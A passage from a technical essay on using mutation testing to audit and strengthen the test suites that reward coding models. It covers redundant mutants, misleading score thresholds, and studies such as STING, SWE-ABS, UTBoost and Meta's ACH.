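| {2024, 2023} | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| {2024, 2023, 1900} | 4/6 | 2/3 |
| {2024, 2023, 1900, 2000} | 6/6 | 3/3 |

The first suite's score of 3/6 is inflated because its three kills all come from the 2023 test and detect the same mistake. The second suite's two scores match only because the redundant mutants happen to cancel out (A and H are killed, B survives). *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants* (Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with a wider gap, in which a single test kills seven of nine killable mutants (78%) but only one of the three in the minimal set (33%).

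### All possible inputs or only the available tests

F fails on every year that isn't divisible by 4. A fails on those years and also on century years such as 1900. F therefore subsumes A no matter which tests a suite contains. Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2014) call this "true" subsumption in *Mutant Subsumption Graphs* and explain that no tool can compute it in general. Tools instead estimate it from the available tests, and researchers call this estimate dynamic subsumption.

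The estimate can miss real differences between mutants. Of the four leap-year tests, only 2000 kills B or D, so the two look like duplicates. But B is wrong for every multiple of 400, while D is right for multiples of 800, so a test with 1600 would kill B but not D.

A weak suite gives a much worse estimate. With only the tests {2024, 2023}, B, C and D look equivalent to the reference because neither test kills them. A and F look like duplicates, and both appear to subsume H. The minimal set then contains one mutant, which the suite kills, so the suite scores 100%. An auditor therefore can't use the suite being audited to decide which mutants are redundant.

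*Do Null-Type Mutation Operators Help Prevent Null-Type Faults?* (2020) notes that a more accurate estimate requires several tests that kill each mutant, and calls this impractical. That is probably true for repositories, but for many short tasks the auditor can reuse the random inputs that help to find equivalent mutants. For the leap-year function, 800 consecutive years cover every case, because all the conditions repeat after that. The auditor doesn't have to add these inputs to the reward test suite.

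New mutants can also change the minimal set. The even-year mutant from the μBERT example fails only on even years that aren't divisible by 4, so it subsumes F and replaces it. The four tests then kill 6 of 7 killable mutants (86%) but only 2 of the 3 in the new minimal set. The value of a full score on a minimal set therefore depends on the mutants and inputs used to build that set.

### How small minimal sets are

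Minimal sets have been a small fraction of all mutants in most experiments. The survey *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) lists three studies in which the fraction was 9%, 4% and 1.2%. In a 2016 study by Kurtz and colleagues, seven small C programs averaged 4,850 mutants each, with an average of 41 in the minimal set.

In *Comparing Mutation Testing at the Levels of Source Code and Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2019), Hariri, Shi and colleagues made 36,528 mutants of 15 Unix utilities. They compared the compiled programs and removed 5.1% of the mutants as equivalent and 12.9% as duplicates, which left 29,955. Only 253 of these were in the minimal sets. That number is probably so low partly because the tests were weak, killing only 28.6% of the remaining mutants. Better tests would have killed more mutants and distinguished between more of them. For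 the utility `dd`, which had only 16 tests, 4,432 mutants shrank to a minimal set of nine.

Redundant mutants matter far more to someone who reads the score than to someone who writes tests. Kurtz and colleagues simulated a tester who picks a surviving mutant at random, adds a test that kills it, removes every other mutant that the test kills, and repeats. With 50 redundant mutants for each one in the minimal set, the tester needed only about 20% more tests than with no redundant mutants, because tests written for other mutants killed most of the redundant ones.

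### When redundancy changes a comparison

In *Higher Accuracy and Lower Run Time*, Just and Schweiggert (2014) measured the inflation in ten Java programs. They removed only mutants that can be identified as redundant by logic alone. In the comparison `a < b`, `a` can be smaller than, equal to or larger than `b`. Replacing the comparison with `false` gives a wrong result only when `a` is smaller, `a <= b` only when the two are equal, and `a != b` only when `a` is larger. Each of the other four replacements is wrong in at least two of these cases, so one of the first three subsumes it. Similar reasoning leaves four of ten mutations for "and" and "or".

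Removing the redundant mutants lowered the score of every suite in the study. Among mutants in code that the tests ran, the overall score fell from 67.9% to 64.4% for the developers' tests and from 54.7% to 48.5% for automatically generated ones. For one program, jaxen, the removal also reversed the order of the two suites. The generated tests led by 64.3% to 55.6% before it, but afterwards the two were practically tied, with the generated tests at 46.1% and the developers' tests at 47.1%.

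Redundant mutants can undermine research that ranks testing methods by mutation score. In *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment*, Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016) estimated that they would compromise the conclusions of more than 60% of arbitrary experiments, for example by giving one method an unfair advantage. According to Guimaraes (2020), the same study found that 68% of recent papers were vulnerable to the problem.

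Redundant mutants also explain why the leap-year suite {2024, 2023, 2000} outscored {2024, 2023, 1900}, even though the second suite is better for a policy that often writes the every-fourth-year rule. Both suites score 2/3 on the minimal set of mutants, so using that set removes the first suite's false advantage but doesn't show which suite is better.

A minimal set can also give too much weight to an unlikely mistake. The suite {2024, 2023, 1900, 1600} kills every killable mutant except D, which replaces 400 with 800. Few people or models would make that mistake, whereas forgetting the 400-year rule altogether, as in B, is quite plausible, and this suite catches it. Yet it scores 5/6 on all killable mutants and only 2/3 on the minimal set. P. Zhang and colleagues built a framework called ASSENT to compare measures of test suites, and found that the ordinary mutation score and the score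 on subsuming mutants were both among the best when judged on real faults. The minimal-set score is therefore a useful second figure, but there is little reason to report it alone.

### Reducing redundancy without a strong suite

Identifying redundant mutants exactly requires running every mutant on every test. *Mutant reduction evaluation* (2021) describes this as contrary to the purpose of reducing the number of mutants, and uses coverage in place of the kill results. Coverage is little help on short functions. *Cerebro* predicts from the code which mutants are subsuming, before any test runs.

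Removing duplicates is safer because it loses no information. In compiled languages, the auditor can find duplicates by comparing the compiled mutants with each other, as with the reference. Duplicates also help detect flaky tests, because if a test kills one duplicate but not the other, its result is unreliable. Hariri and colleagues excluded several programs from their study after finding such tests.

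The auditor can also avoid making some redundant mutants. For `i < 42`, PIT's stronger set of operators produces `i <= 42`, `true` and `false`, but not `i > 42` or `i >= 42`. PIT's creator, Henry, explains in *Less is more* that any suite that kills the first three mutants also kills the other two. This is less certain when a condition runs many times, as in a loop. Kurtz and colleagues cite work showing that subsumption between such replacements doesn't always hold when a kill depends on the program's final output.

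Another option is to weight each mutant by one divided by the number of tests that kill it, so that easy kills count for less. With the four leap-year tests, A and H each get a weight of 1/2 and the other killable mutants get 1. The suite {2024, 2023} then scores 40% instead of 50%. But B and D still count twice for one missing test, and the weights depend heavily on the pool of tests. The suite {2024, 2023, 1900} scores 60% with weights from the four tests and about 10% with weights from 800 consecutive years, where D alone accounts for more than half of the total. Weights may help to rank surviving mutants for review, but they are a poor basis for a published score.

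The most practical option is probably to report a separate score for each type of fault. This requires no extra test runs and keeps a large group of easy mutants from hiding a weak result on other types.

### What a 90% threshold accepts

Someone assembling thousands of training tasks may want a simple rule, such as accepting every task whose suite scores above 90%. The following suite would pass.

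| Type of fault | Mutants | Killed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison at a limit | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Logic | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Return value replaced with `None` or a fixed number | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All types | 140 | 128 | 91% |

Almost any test that checks the result kills all 100 return-value mutants. Without them, the suite scores 28/40, or 70%. If a suite kills a share $s$ of $h$ harder mutants, the number of easy mutants that will lift it to a threshold $t$ is

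$$m = \frac{h(t-s)}{1-t}.$$

If the threshold is 90%, a suite that kills every easy mutant and 70% of the harder ones passes when there are at least two easy mutants for each harder one, and a suite that kills only the easy mutants passes when there are at least nine.

The leap-year suite {2024, 2023} can pass in the same way. It kills 3 of the 6 killable mutants. If another operator adds 30 mutants that return something other than true or false, either test alone kills all 30, and the score rises from 50% to 92% (33/36). The suite still accepts the every-fourth-year rule, and its score on the minimal set is still 1/3.

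Real programs show a similar gap. Kurtz and colleagues chose tests that killed every killable mutant from a standard small set of operators, then ran them against the mutants from all the operators. The tests scored above 90% on all seven programs, so they would have met the threshold every time. On the minimal sets of mutants, the same tests scored between 63% and 79%.

A threshold can also reject a suite that needs only a small repair. The suite {2024, 2023, 2000} scored 67% on cosmic-ray's mutants, and adding one test raised its score to 97%. In a large collection of tasks, a threshold could favour those whose reference solutions produce many easy mutants, regardless of how good their tests are.

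Henry advises against tracking the score at all, partly because enabling more operators can raise it without any change to the tests. If a project needs a cut-off, it should choose the operators in advance, remove duplicate mutants, and set a minimum score for each type of fault. Even if the score is 95%, a single confirmed gap should be a reason to repair the suite, because one wrong program that passes the tests is enough for a policy to get full reward.

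## Writing tests that kill survivors and still accept correct programs

Once the auditor has confirmed that a surviving mutant exposes a real gap in the tests, writing a test that kills it can be easy. It is harder to do so without rejecting correct programs that differ from the reference solution in harmless ways.

The auditor can repeat these steps until no confirmed gaps remain:

1. Choose a surviving mutant and an input on which it is wrong.
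2. Write a test that runs this input and checks the result that the task requires.
3. Run the test on the reference solution, the mutant and several other correct programs.
4. Keep the test if only the mutant fails. Otherwise, revise it or throw it away.
5. Run the new test on the remaining survivors and cross off those it kills.

If the reference fails the new test, the test probably expects the wrong result, although the reference may be wrong. This check matters most for tests written by models. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote failed on the reference. If the mutant passes, the test still doesn't detect it. If another correct program fails, the test is too strict.

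### A gap in Django's tests

In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated most of this loop in a system called STING (renamed PROBE in a later version of the paper). They ran it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues from Python projects. The benchmark is used to evaluate coding agents, not to train them, but its tasks have the same form as training tasks, and new tests can be tried on the thousands of patches that agents have submitted.

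In one task, django-11276, the issue describes a change to the output of `escape()`, a function in the web framework Django that replaces special characters in text with codes that are safe in a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and has to reverse those codes first, so the developers' patch changes both functions. Their test checks only `escape()`.

STING created a mutant by changing the logic of `urlize()` in the developers' patch, and the mutant passed every existing test. A language model then compared the mutant with the original patch and wrote a test that sends text through both functions and checks the resulting link.

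| Program | Existing test (`escape()` only) | New test (`escape()`, then `urlize()`) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference patch, which changes both functions | passes | passes |
| Mutant, with faulty logic in `urlize()` | passes | fails |
| Patch by the coding agent Trae, which changes only `escape()` | passes | fails |

Trae's patch and the mutant are different programs, but both go wrong in the same untested place, so the test catches Trae's mistake even though STING did not use Trae's patch to write it. An auditor who writes tests to kill mutants relies on this coupling.

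### What survives in real repositories

STING mutates only the functions that the reference patch changes, or the changed lines if they lie outside any function. It tries each of 32 mutation operators ten times at random places, and asks GPT-5-mini for ten more mutants per task. The operators produced 209 survivors in 50 tasks, and GPT-5-mini produced 1,915 survivors in 380 tasks. Together they produced at least one survivor in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%).

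The 77% figure reflects a deliberate search for gaps, because the prompt includes the existing tests and instructs the model to write mutants that are likely to pass them. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary mistake would pass. It also includes some doubtful cases. STING relies partly on a language model to remove equivalent mutants, and it produced candidate tests for only 236 of the 385 tasks. The other 149 may include equivalent mutants, permitted alternatives and real gaps that the model failed to expose.

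More than half of the survivors of both kinds changed a condition. The operator with the most survivors, 55 of the 209, replaced a condition with `False`. If such a mutant survives, no test depends on what the program does when that condition is true.

Li and colleagues also examined 77 of the tasks by hand to see why the tests had missed the mutants, and found four patterns.

| Weakness in the tests | Share of tasks | Example from Django |
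|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 55.8% | A fix passes several security settings to a database program, but the test tries only one |
| Part of the patch never runs | 19.5% | A fix supports both a default method and a custom one, but the test covers only the custom one |
| Weak assertions | 16.9% | A fix returns `Page` objects, but the test turns the result into a list and checks only its contents |
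| Missing surroundings | 7.8% | The test always starts with no stored password and assumes that the database command succeeds |

The most common weakness is also the easiest to repair, because the auditor can often add inputs to an existing test. Auditors can more easily overlook the third weakness, because line coverage can already be complete when it is present.

### Which submitted patches the new tests reject

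STING's language model wrote 1,316 tests that passed on the reference and killed a survivor. Further checks for over-strict tests removed 302 (23%), leaving 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. In those tasks, the new tests raised line coverage of the patched code from 40.8% to 51.6%, which still left almost half of the relevant lines unexecuted.

Li and colleagues then reran the patches of ten leading agents against the new tests. The percentage of tasks each agent solved fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points, or 6.6 on average. The new tests rejected 329 of about 3,850 patches that had passed before. Tests based on the language model's mutants caught 317 of these, and tests based on operator mutants caught only 12 more. Repeating the test-writing step twice gave average drops of 7.1 and 6.2 points, so the result doesn't depend much on chance in the model's output.

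The drop would be misleading if the new tests rejected correct patches. Two team members examined 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged all 66 incorrect, although the paper mentions one ambiguous case elsewhere. If one of the 66 was rejected by mistake, up to 7% of all 329 rejections could be mistakes, at 95% confidence.

In 36 of the 66 cases, the new test used an input for which correct behaviour and similar but incorrect behaviour gave different results. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for instance, the old inputs gave the same result whether the program rounded a number or cut off its decimals. Another 27 tests followed a result through a second function, as in the `urlize()` example. The last three repeated an operation after the program's state had changed.

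### How much the mutants add

A language model can also write extra tests without using mutants. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose where to add tests and write them, using the issue, the existing tests and the repository. They ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original suite. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak.

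In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, `x` and `y`. The original test removed data from both. When a new test removed data only from `x`, an agent's patch that had passed the original test failed with an error.

UTBoost reports finding weak tests in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where it rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed. Its method needs at least one passing patch per task, and agents had solved only 81.6% of the tasks at the time. Mutation testing doesn't need a patch from an agent, so it can also check the tests for unsolved tasks.

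Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the software that reads the benchmark's test results from a text log. It misread the names of tests whose output ran over two lines. Correcting this and similar errors exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passing. After adding a test, an auditor should therefore run the killed mutant through the entire reward calculation and confirm that it earns no reward.

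Li and colleagues reran UTBoost with GPT-5-mini on the patches from their ten agents. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and STING rejected 329, with only 14 in common. The two methods therefore seem to find mostly different gaps, and an auditor who has both mutants and submitted patches should use both methods. But mistaken rejections could also produce a small overlap, and the hand check covered only STING's rejections.

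*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly what mutants add to tests that a model writes anyway. The system first has GPT-5 write extra tests from the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. It then identifies code that affects or depends on the patched lines, and has the model write tests for any of that code still uncovered. Finally, the model writes up to two mutants per task that pass the developers' tests, and a new test for each mutant that also passes the enlarged suite.

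One of these mutants comes from the astronomy library astropy. To resolve the issue, a file reader must ignore capitalization. The mutant recognizes the special value "NO" when it is written as "NO" or "no" but not as "No", and the original tests covered only the first two.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches, written by 30 leading agents, that had passed the original suites. They counted a task as strengthened if at least one of its patches now failed.

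| Tests added to the original suite | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests, without coverage or mutants | 190 | 10.34 points |
| The same, plus tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| The same, plus tests for surviving mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

The full system rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Mutants accounted for 53 of the 251 strengthened tasks and a little over a fifth of the drop. The preprint's text gives 44 tasks, but its table and the conference slides support 53. About three quarters of the strengthened tasks needed neither mutants nor coverage.

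This comparison somewhat understates the value of mutants, since they could only expose gaps that the earlier steps had left. It may also overstate their value, because more unguided tests might have found some of the same 53, and the experiment has no control for this. For an auditor with a small budget, it makes sense to ask a model for more tests first and then use mutants to look for what those tests miss. The extra work isn't expensive, as SWE-ABS cost about $2.50 per task, compared with $1.60 for UTBoost.

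The results were similar on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. The system strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 sampled tasks. Tasks that are harder for agents don't necessarily have better tests.

The team also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of mistake, but the two published breakdowns differ. The preprint attributes 47% to faulty logic, 35% to incomplete fixes, 7% to wrong data types, 6% to boundary cases, 1% to off-by-one errors and 4% to other causes. Slides for the conference version of *SWE-ABS* give 46% for faulty logic, 29% for incomplete fixes, 13% for wrong data types and 12% for boundary cases, which now include off-by-one errors. The slides also report an agreement of 0.67 between the people who sorted the patches, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but faulty logic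 and incomplete fixes together account for at least three quarters of the patches in both versions. Mutants imitate the incomplete fixes well, but not all of the faulty logic.

### Why the studies report different drops

SWE-ABS lowered scores more than twice as much as STING did on the same benchmark. The results for UTBoost also depend on who ran the comparison.

| System and study | Patches rejected | Average drop in score |
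|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, in the SWE-ABS study | 105 of 11,041 (1.0%) | 0.70 points |
| UTBoost, in the STING study | 129 of about 3,850 (3.3%) | 2.4 points |
| STING | 329 of about 3,850 (8.5%) | 6.6 points |
| SWE-ABS | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | 14.56 points |

The choice of agents doesn't explain the difference between STING and SWE-ABS. Eight agents appear in both studies, and their scores fell by an average of 7.2 points with STING's tests and 14.6 points with SWE-ABS's.

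The methods differ in several ways that probably matter more. STING writes a test only where a mutant has survived, whereas SWE-ABS starts with unguided tests, which lowered scores by 10.34 points on their own. SWE-ABS also used GPT-5, a stronger model than GPT-5-mini. STING deletes any test that looks over-strict, which may also remove some useful checks. The SWE-ABS team instead found over-strict tests in 53 tasks, corrected them by hand and kept those tasks in the results. Without those tests, the drop is 11.22 points and the number of rejected patches is 1,683. Over-strict tests that the team missed could account for some of the remaining difference.

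The numbers of tasks aren't directly comparable either. STING counts the 211 tasks that received a new test, while SWE-ABS counts the 251 tasks in which a new test rejected at least one agent's patch. Testing more agents can raise the SWE-ABS count without any change to the tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues say that their system strengthens 25 times as many tasks as UTBoost, but they count 10 tasks for UTBoost. UTBoost reports 26, which would make the ratio about 10.

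Even the larger drop may leave many wrong patches undetected. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 29.6% of the accepted patches examined on this benchmark were judged wrong, though those patches came from different agents.

### Mutation-guided tests at Meta

Industrial experience supports the claim that mutants lead to tests that coverage alone would miss. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system used to protect Meta's Android apps against privacy bugs. ACH gives a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, the code change from an earlier privacy bug and prompts it to introduce similar faults in other parts of the code. If the altered code compiles and passes the existing tests, ACH prompts the same model to write a test that kills the mutant.

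ACH examined 10,795 classes and obtained 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests. It discarded about half as equivalent or doubtful, which left 4,660. From these it produced 571 new tests, which killed about 12% of the remaining mutants. Almost half of the new tests (277) ran no new lines, so a tool that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded them. Meta's earlier tool, which aimed for coverage, produced tests for 32% of the classes, compared with 5% for ACH, but killed only 2% of the mutants.

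To save computation, ACH asks the model whether each mutant is equivalent before trying to write a test. On a sample of 381 mutants, the model's "equivalent" labels had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47, counting "unsure" as equivalent. Deleting the comments that the model had added, then discarding any mutant whose code was identical to the original, raised these to 0.95 and 0.96. The improvement was so large because the model had often added only a comment announcing a bug, which then misled it when it judged the mutant.

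The engineers see only tests that have killed a mutant, so this filter's errors never reach them. The follow-up paper *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) also points out that showing only these tests avoids the problem of equivalent mutants.

Engineers accepted 140 of the 191 tests they reviewed (73%). They judged only 36% of the tests they rated for relevance to be related to privacy, and accepted many tests for other reasons, such as covering an awkward special case. The acceptance rate was 90% in the Messenger team and 56% in the WhatsApp team, which Foster and colleagues attribute to different team cultures.

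This is good evidence that the tests help people who maintain the code, but a reward test has a different purpose. Meta's engineers want a warning whenever existing behaviour changes by accident, whereas a policy writes a new program and may choose any behaviour the task allows.

### Do stronger tests tie programs to the reference?

A serious objection to killing as many mutants as possible is that the suite could reject more and more correct programs as its mutation score rises, because each new test takes its expected result from the reference. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an extra test can never make the suite accept a program that it previously rejected. Five new tests that each independently reject 1% of correct programs would together reject about 5%.

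Developers' own tests already reject some correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions, even though software developers had screened the benchmark for such tests when OpenAI created it. Adding tests to a suite doesn't remove these defects, so an auditor should run the old tests, as well as the new ones, on other correct programs.

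STING tries to detect over-strict tests by rewriting the reference in 11 ways that shouldn't change its behaviour. It renames variables and functions, swaps the two sides of a comparison, and reorders statements that don't depend on each other. It splits or merges `if` statements and replaces `for` loops with `while` loops. It also converts between list comprehensions and loops, converts between one-line conditional expressions and `if` blocks, and changes how arithmetic, Boolean expressions and formatted text are written. STING discards any test that fails on a rewritten version, because the test probably depends on how the code is written. A language model then screens the remaining tests.

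A few of the rewrites can change a program's behavior. For example, replacing `not (x > y)` with `x <= y` changes the result if `x` is NaN, the value for an undefined number, so STING could discard a valid test that uses NaN.

A more important weakness is that all the rewritten programs produce the same output as the reference. They can expose a test that depends on a private variable name, but not one that requires an unnecessary detail of the output. SWE-ABS produced such a test for pytest-7205, a task from the testing tool pytest, which crashed when displaying a certain kind of data under strict settings. The developers' patch displays the data safely and shortens it to 42 characters, although the issue doesn't specify a limit and the function they used defaults to 240. The new test required at most 42 characters. Every faithful rewrite of the patch also stops at 42, so this test would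 pass STING's rewriting check, and only the language model's screening could catch it.

As a safeguard, SWE-ABS has the model review its first tests and generalize any that are too closely tied to the reference. In one astropy task, the model replaced a check for an exact error message with a check for a few key words and column names. The new test is better, but it still requires the words "expected" and "found", which a clear error message doesn't have to contain.

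The system also has three models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent mutant. Their labels matched human labels for 98 of 100 mutants. But a mutant that truly behaves like the reference has the same limitation as STING's rewrites. The preprint's example of an equivalent mutant differs from the reference only in a missing comment, so it could hardly reveal an over-strict test.

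After all these steps, the team inspected the new tests by hand and found over-strict ones in 53 of the 500 tasks. They call this a false negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with over-strict tests, not the share of correct patches rejected. An over-strict test might reject nearly every correct patch for its task or almost none. The share is higher among the tasks that the system strengthened, where 45 of 251 (18%) had needed manual correction.

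STING's result is more reassuring. If at most 7% of its 329 rejections were mistakes, it wrongly rejected at most about 23 patches. Even if 30% of the roughly 3,850 accepted patches were wrong, 23 would be less than 1% of the correct ones. This estimate relies on the team's own judgement of the rejected patches, and it covers only ten agents, whose correct patches may vary less than those of a policy in training. On this evidence, tests can kill mutants without being over-strict, but automatic safeguards don't reliably prevent over-strict tests.

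### When it is unclear what the task requires

Some disputed tests can't be settled by better filtering, because the task itself is unclear. In django-10973, the issue asks Django to start a database program with Python's `subprocess.run` and to pass the password in an environment variable. Environment variables must contain text, so the reference converts the password with `str()`:

```python
if passwd:
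    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

A mutant without `str()` works when the password is stored as text but crashes when it is a number. The original test used only text passwords, so SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric one. The new test passes on the reference and fails without `str()`, which meets the first two requirements for keeping a test. It also rejects 25 agents' patches that lack the conversion.

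Yu, Cao and colleagues consider these 25 patches wrong, which is defensible because a password stored as a number in a settings file would make them crash. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. When so many agents make the same choice, they may share a blind spot, or the test may enforce a requirement that nobody stated. Rewriting the reference can't settle which explanation is right, because every faithful rewrite keeps the conversion.

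If numeric passwords matter, the designer of a training task can say so in the task and keep the test. Otherwise, the designer should remove it.

The most direct way to check whether a test is over-strict is to run it on independent correct programs, such as accepted contest submissions or model-written patches that a reviewer has confirmed. The reviewer should judge the patches before learning which ones the new test rejects. If a test rejects many patches that passed the old suite, the auditor should examine the test before concluding that the patches are wrong.

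An over-strict test often needs only a looser assertion. The input that exposed the mutant can stay the same.

| Task | Over-strict check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|
| Display data without crashing (pytest-7205) | The displayed text has at most 42 characters | The command finishes and displays the data |
| Report a missing column (the astropy task) | The error message matches the reference word for word | The program raises the right type of error and names the missing column |
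| Find two numbers in 1, 4, 2, 3 that add up to 5 | The answer is 1 and 4 | Both numbers come from the list and their sum is 5 |

After loosening a test, the auditor has to run it on the mutant again. In the last row, a mutant that returns 1 and 2 still fails, because the sum is wrong. The mutant that searches from the right and returns 2 and 3 now passes, as it should. If no looser check can kill a mutant, the auditor should reconsider whether the task rules out that mutant's behaviour.

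## Selecting tests and training test writers by the mutants they kill

After strengthening thousands of tasks, an auditor has many tests, and all of a task's tests may run each time the policy submits a program for it. The table of which tests kill which mutants can help the auditor decide which tests to keep. Kills can also serve as a reward for training a model to write better tests. Both uses fit the tests to one set of mutants, so the resulting tests may be worse at catching other wrong programs.

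### Choosing a few tests that keep all the kills

Test-suite reduction means finding the smallest set of tests that kills every mutant the full suite kills. This is the set-cover problem, which is usually too slow to solve exactly for large suites. The usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the test that kills the most remaining mutants until none are left. With $m$ mutants, it picks at most about $1+\ln m$ times as many tests as the best solution.

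On the original leap-year kill table, the algorithm takes three rounds.

| Round | Mutants left to kill | New kills by 2024 | By 2023 | By 1900 | By 2000 | Test picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, F, H | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2023 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 0 | | 1 | 2 | 2000 |
| 3 | C | 0 | | 1 | | 1900 |

The algorithm drops 2024 because 2023 already kills H. This leaves the suite that kills all six killable mutants but accepts `y%400==0`.

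The auditor can keep 2024 by adding the mutant that replaces `y%4==0` with `False`, which only 2024 kills. Requiring two tests for each mutant whenever two are available also keeps 2024, because H then needs both 2024 and 2023. This second method doesn't depend on thinking of the right mutant, and it lowers the risk of masking that How Tai Wah found in minimized test sets.

Reduction can also preserve bad tests. If the only test that kills some mutant is over-strict, the algorithm has to keep it, so it makes sense to remove over-strict tests before reducing the suite.

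### How a reduced suite does on a new model's programs

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced EvalPlus and used it to add tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each task, and a program randomly altered these to produce about 1,000 more. The expected results came from the reference solutions, many of which Liu and colleagues corrected first. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models revise code over several turns, still uses these suites.

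Since 764 tests can be slow to run, Liu and colleagues also reduced the suites with the greedy algorithm. They tried three targets: covering the same branches of the reference solution as the full suite, killing the same mutants, and rejecting the same wrong programs by language models. When evaluating a model, they selected tests for the third target without using that model's own programs. Every reduced suite kept the original tests. The table shows the results for GPT-4, which wrote one program per task. The last column is calculated from the published pass rates.

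| Tests | Average number per task | GPT-4's programs that pass | Programs rejected that the original tests accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% | |
| Selected by branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Selected by mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Selected by other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| Selected by all three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full suite | 764 | 76.2% | 20 |

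Selecting tests by the mutants they killed kept fewer than half of the extra rejections, while selecting them by other models' mistakes kept four fifths. Killing the mutants took fewer than two extra tests per task, so the mutants were probably too easy to kill for this method to keep many of the useful inputs. Wrong programs from other models worked better because different models often fail on the same inputs. An auditor who has such programs should use them to select tests, with the mutants as a supplement.

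The combined selection missed 3 of GPT-4's 20 wrong programs and 3 of ChatGPT's 16. It missed at most one for each of the other 17 models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were the strongest models compared, so the selected tests may be worse at catching stronger models' mistakes, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

The same question arises when developers reduce the tests for ordinary software and the software then changes. Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) point out that two decades of research had evaluated reduced suites with planted faults, so it was unclear how well those suites would catch faults that arise in real software development. A policy also changes during training, and training reinforces any wrong programs that a reduced suite misses.

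A safer way to save time is to run the selected tests first and the rest only on programs that pass them. Under an all-or-nothing reward, this gives the same verdict as running the full suite. If 30% of programs pass 16 selected tests, the average program needs at most about 240 test runs instead of 764.

### Paying a model for the mutants its tests kill

Three projects from 2026 use GRPO to train models to write tests, rewarding them partly for killing mutants. All three run the tests to count the kills, whereas Bruches and colleagues suggest predicting the result.

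Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, score the tests in a suite one after another and pay only for mutants that no earlier test has killed. The reward for test number $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{\text{fail}} & \text{if the test fails on the reference solution} \\ -0.5\,e^{t/10} & \text{if it passes but kills no new mutant} \\ 0.05\,Q_t + \beta\,\Delta_t & \text{if it passes and kills new mutants.} \end{cases}$$

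$R_{\text{fail}}$ is a negative number, $\Delta_t$ is the total weight of the newly killed mutants, and $\beta$ sets how much they add to the reward. $Q_t$ is a score for the kind of assertion, and is higher for strict comparisons than for vague ones. The penalty in the second line grows with each test, which discourages long suites. The total reward is the sum of the $r_t$ divided by the square root of the number of tests.

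Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, first score the suite as a whole:

$$q = 0.2 \times \text{share of tests that pass on the reference} + 0.8 \times \text{mutation score}.$$

The model writes eight suites per task. A suite receives a bonus unless another of the eight has at least as high a score with no more tests, and is strictly better in one of these respects. GRPO would normally give every part of a suite the same advantage. Ockhamareto therefore adjusts the advantage of each test's text by

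$$o_k = 0.5\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the fraction of all mutants that test $k$ is the first to kill, or a fixed penalty if the test fails on the reference, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average over the suite.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, train one model to write both a patch for a repository issue and a test for that patch. Fixed operators and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, plant faults in the model's own patch to make eight variants. The model's test then runs on these variants and on patches from its other attempts at the same issue. Only candidates that the benchmark's official tests reject count, and the model never sees those tests. If $S$ is the set of rejected candidates and $K$ is the part of it that the model's test detects, the score for the test is

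$$V = \frac{|K|}{|S|} + 0.5\,[K = S] + h.$$

The middle term is a bonus for detecting every candidate. The last term, $h$, is a penalty for a wrong verdict on the model's own patch: −0.5 if the test accepts an incorrect patch, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

$$R = 3C + V + 0.4E + 0.2P,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the patch passes the official tests and 0 otherwise, and $E$ and $P$ give small rewards for editing a plausible place and reproducing the bug first. The terms other than $3C$ can differ by at most 2.6 between two attempts, so a correct patch always earns more than an incorrect one.

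A successful attempt can also earn credit for individual assertions. Each detected candidate is worth one unit (or a different weight, depending on the type of fault), and the assertions that detect it share this equally:

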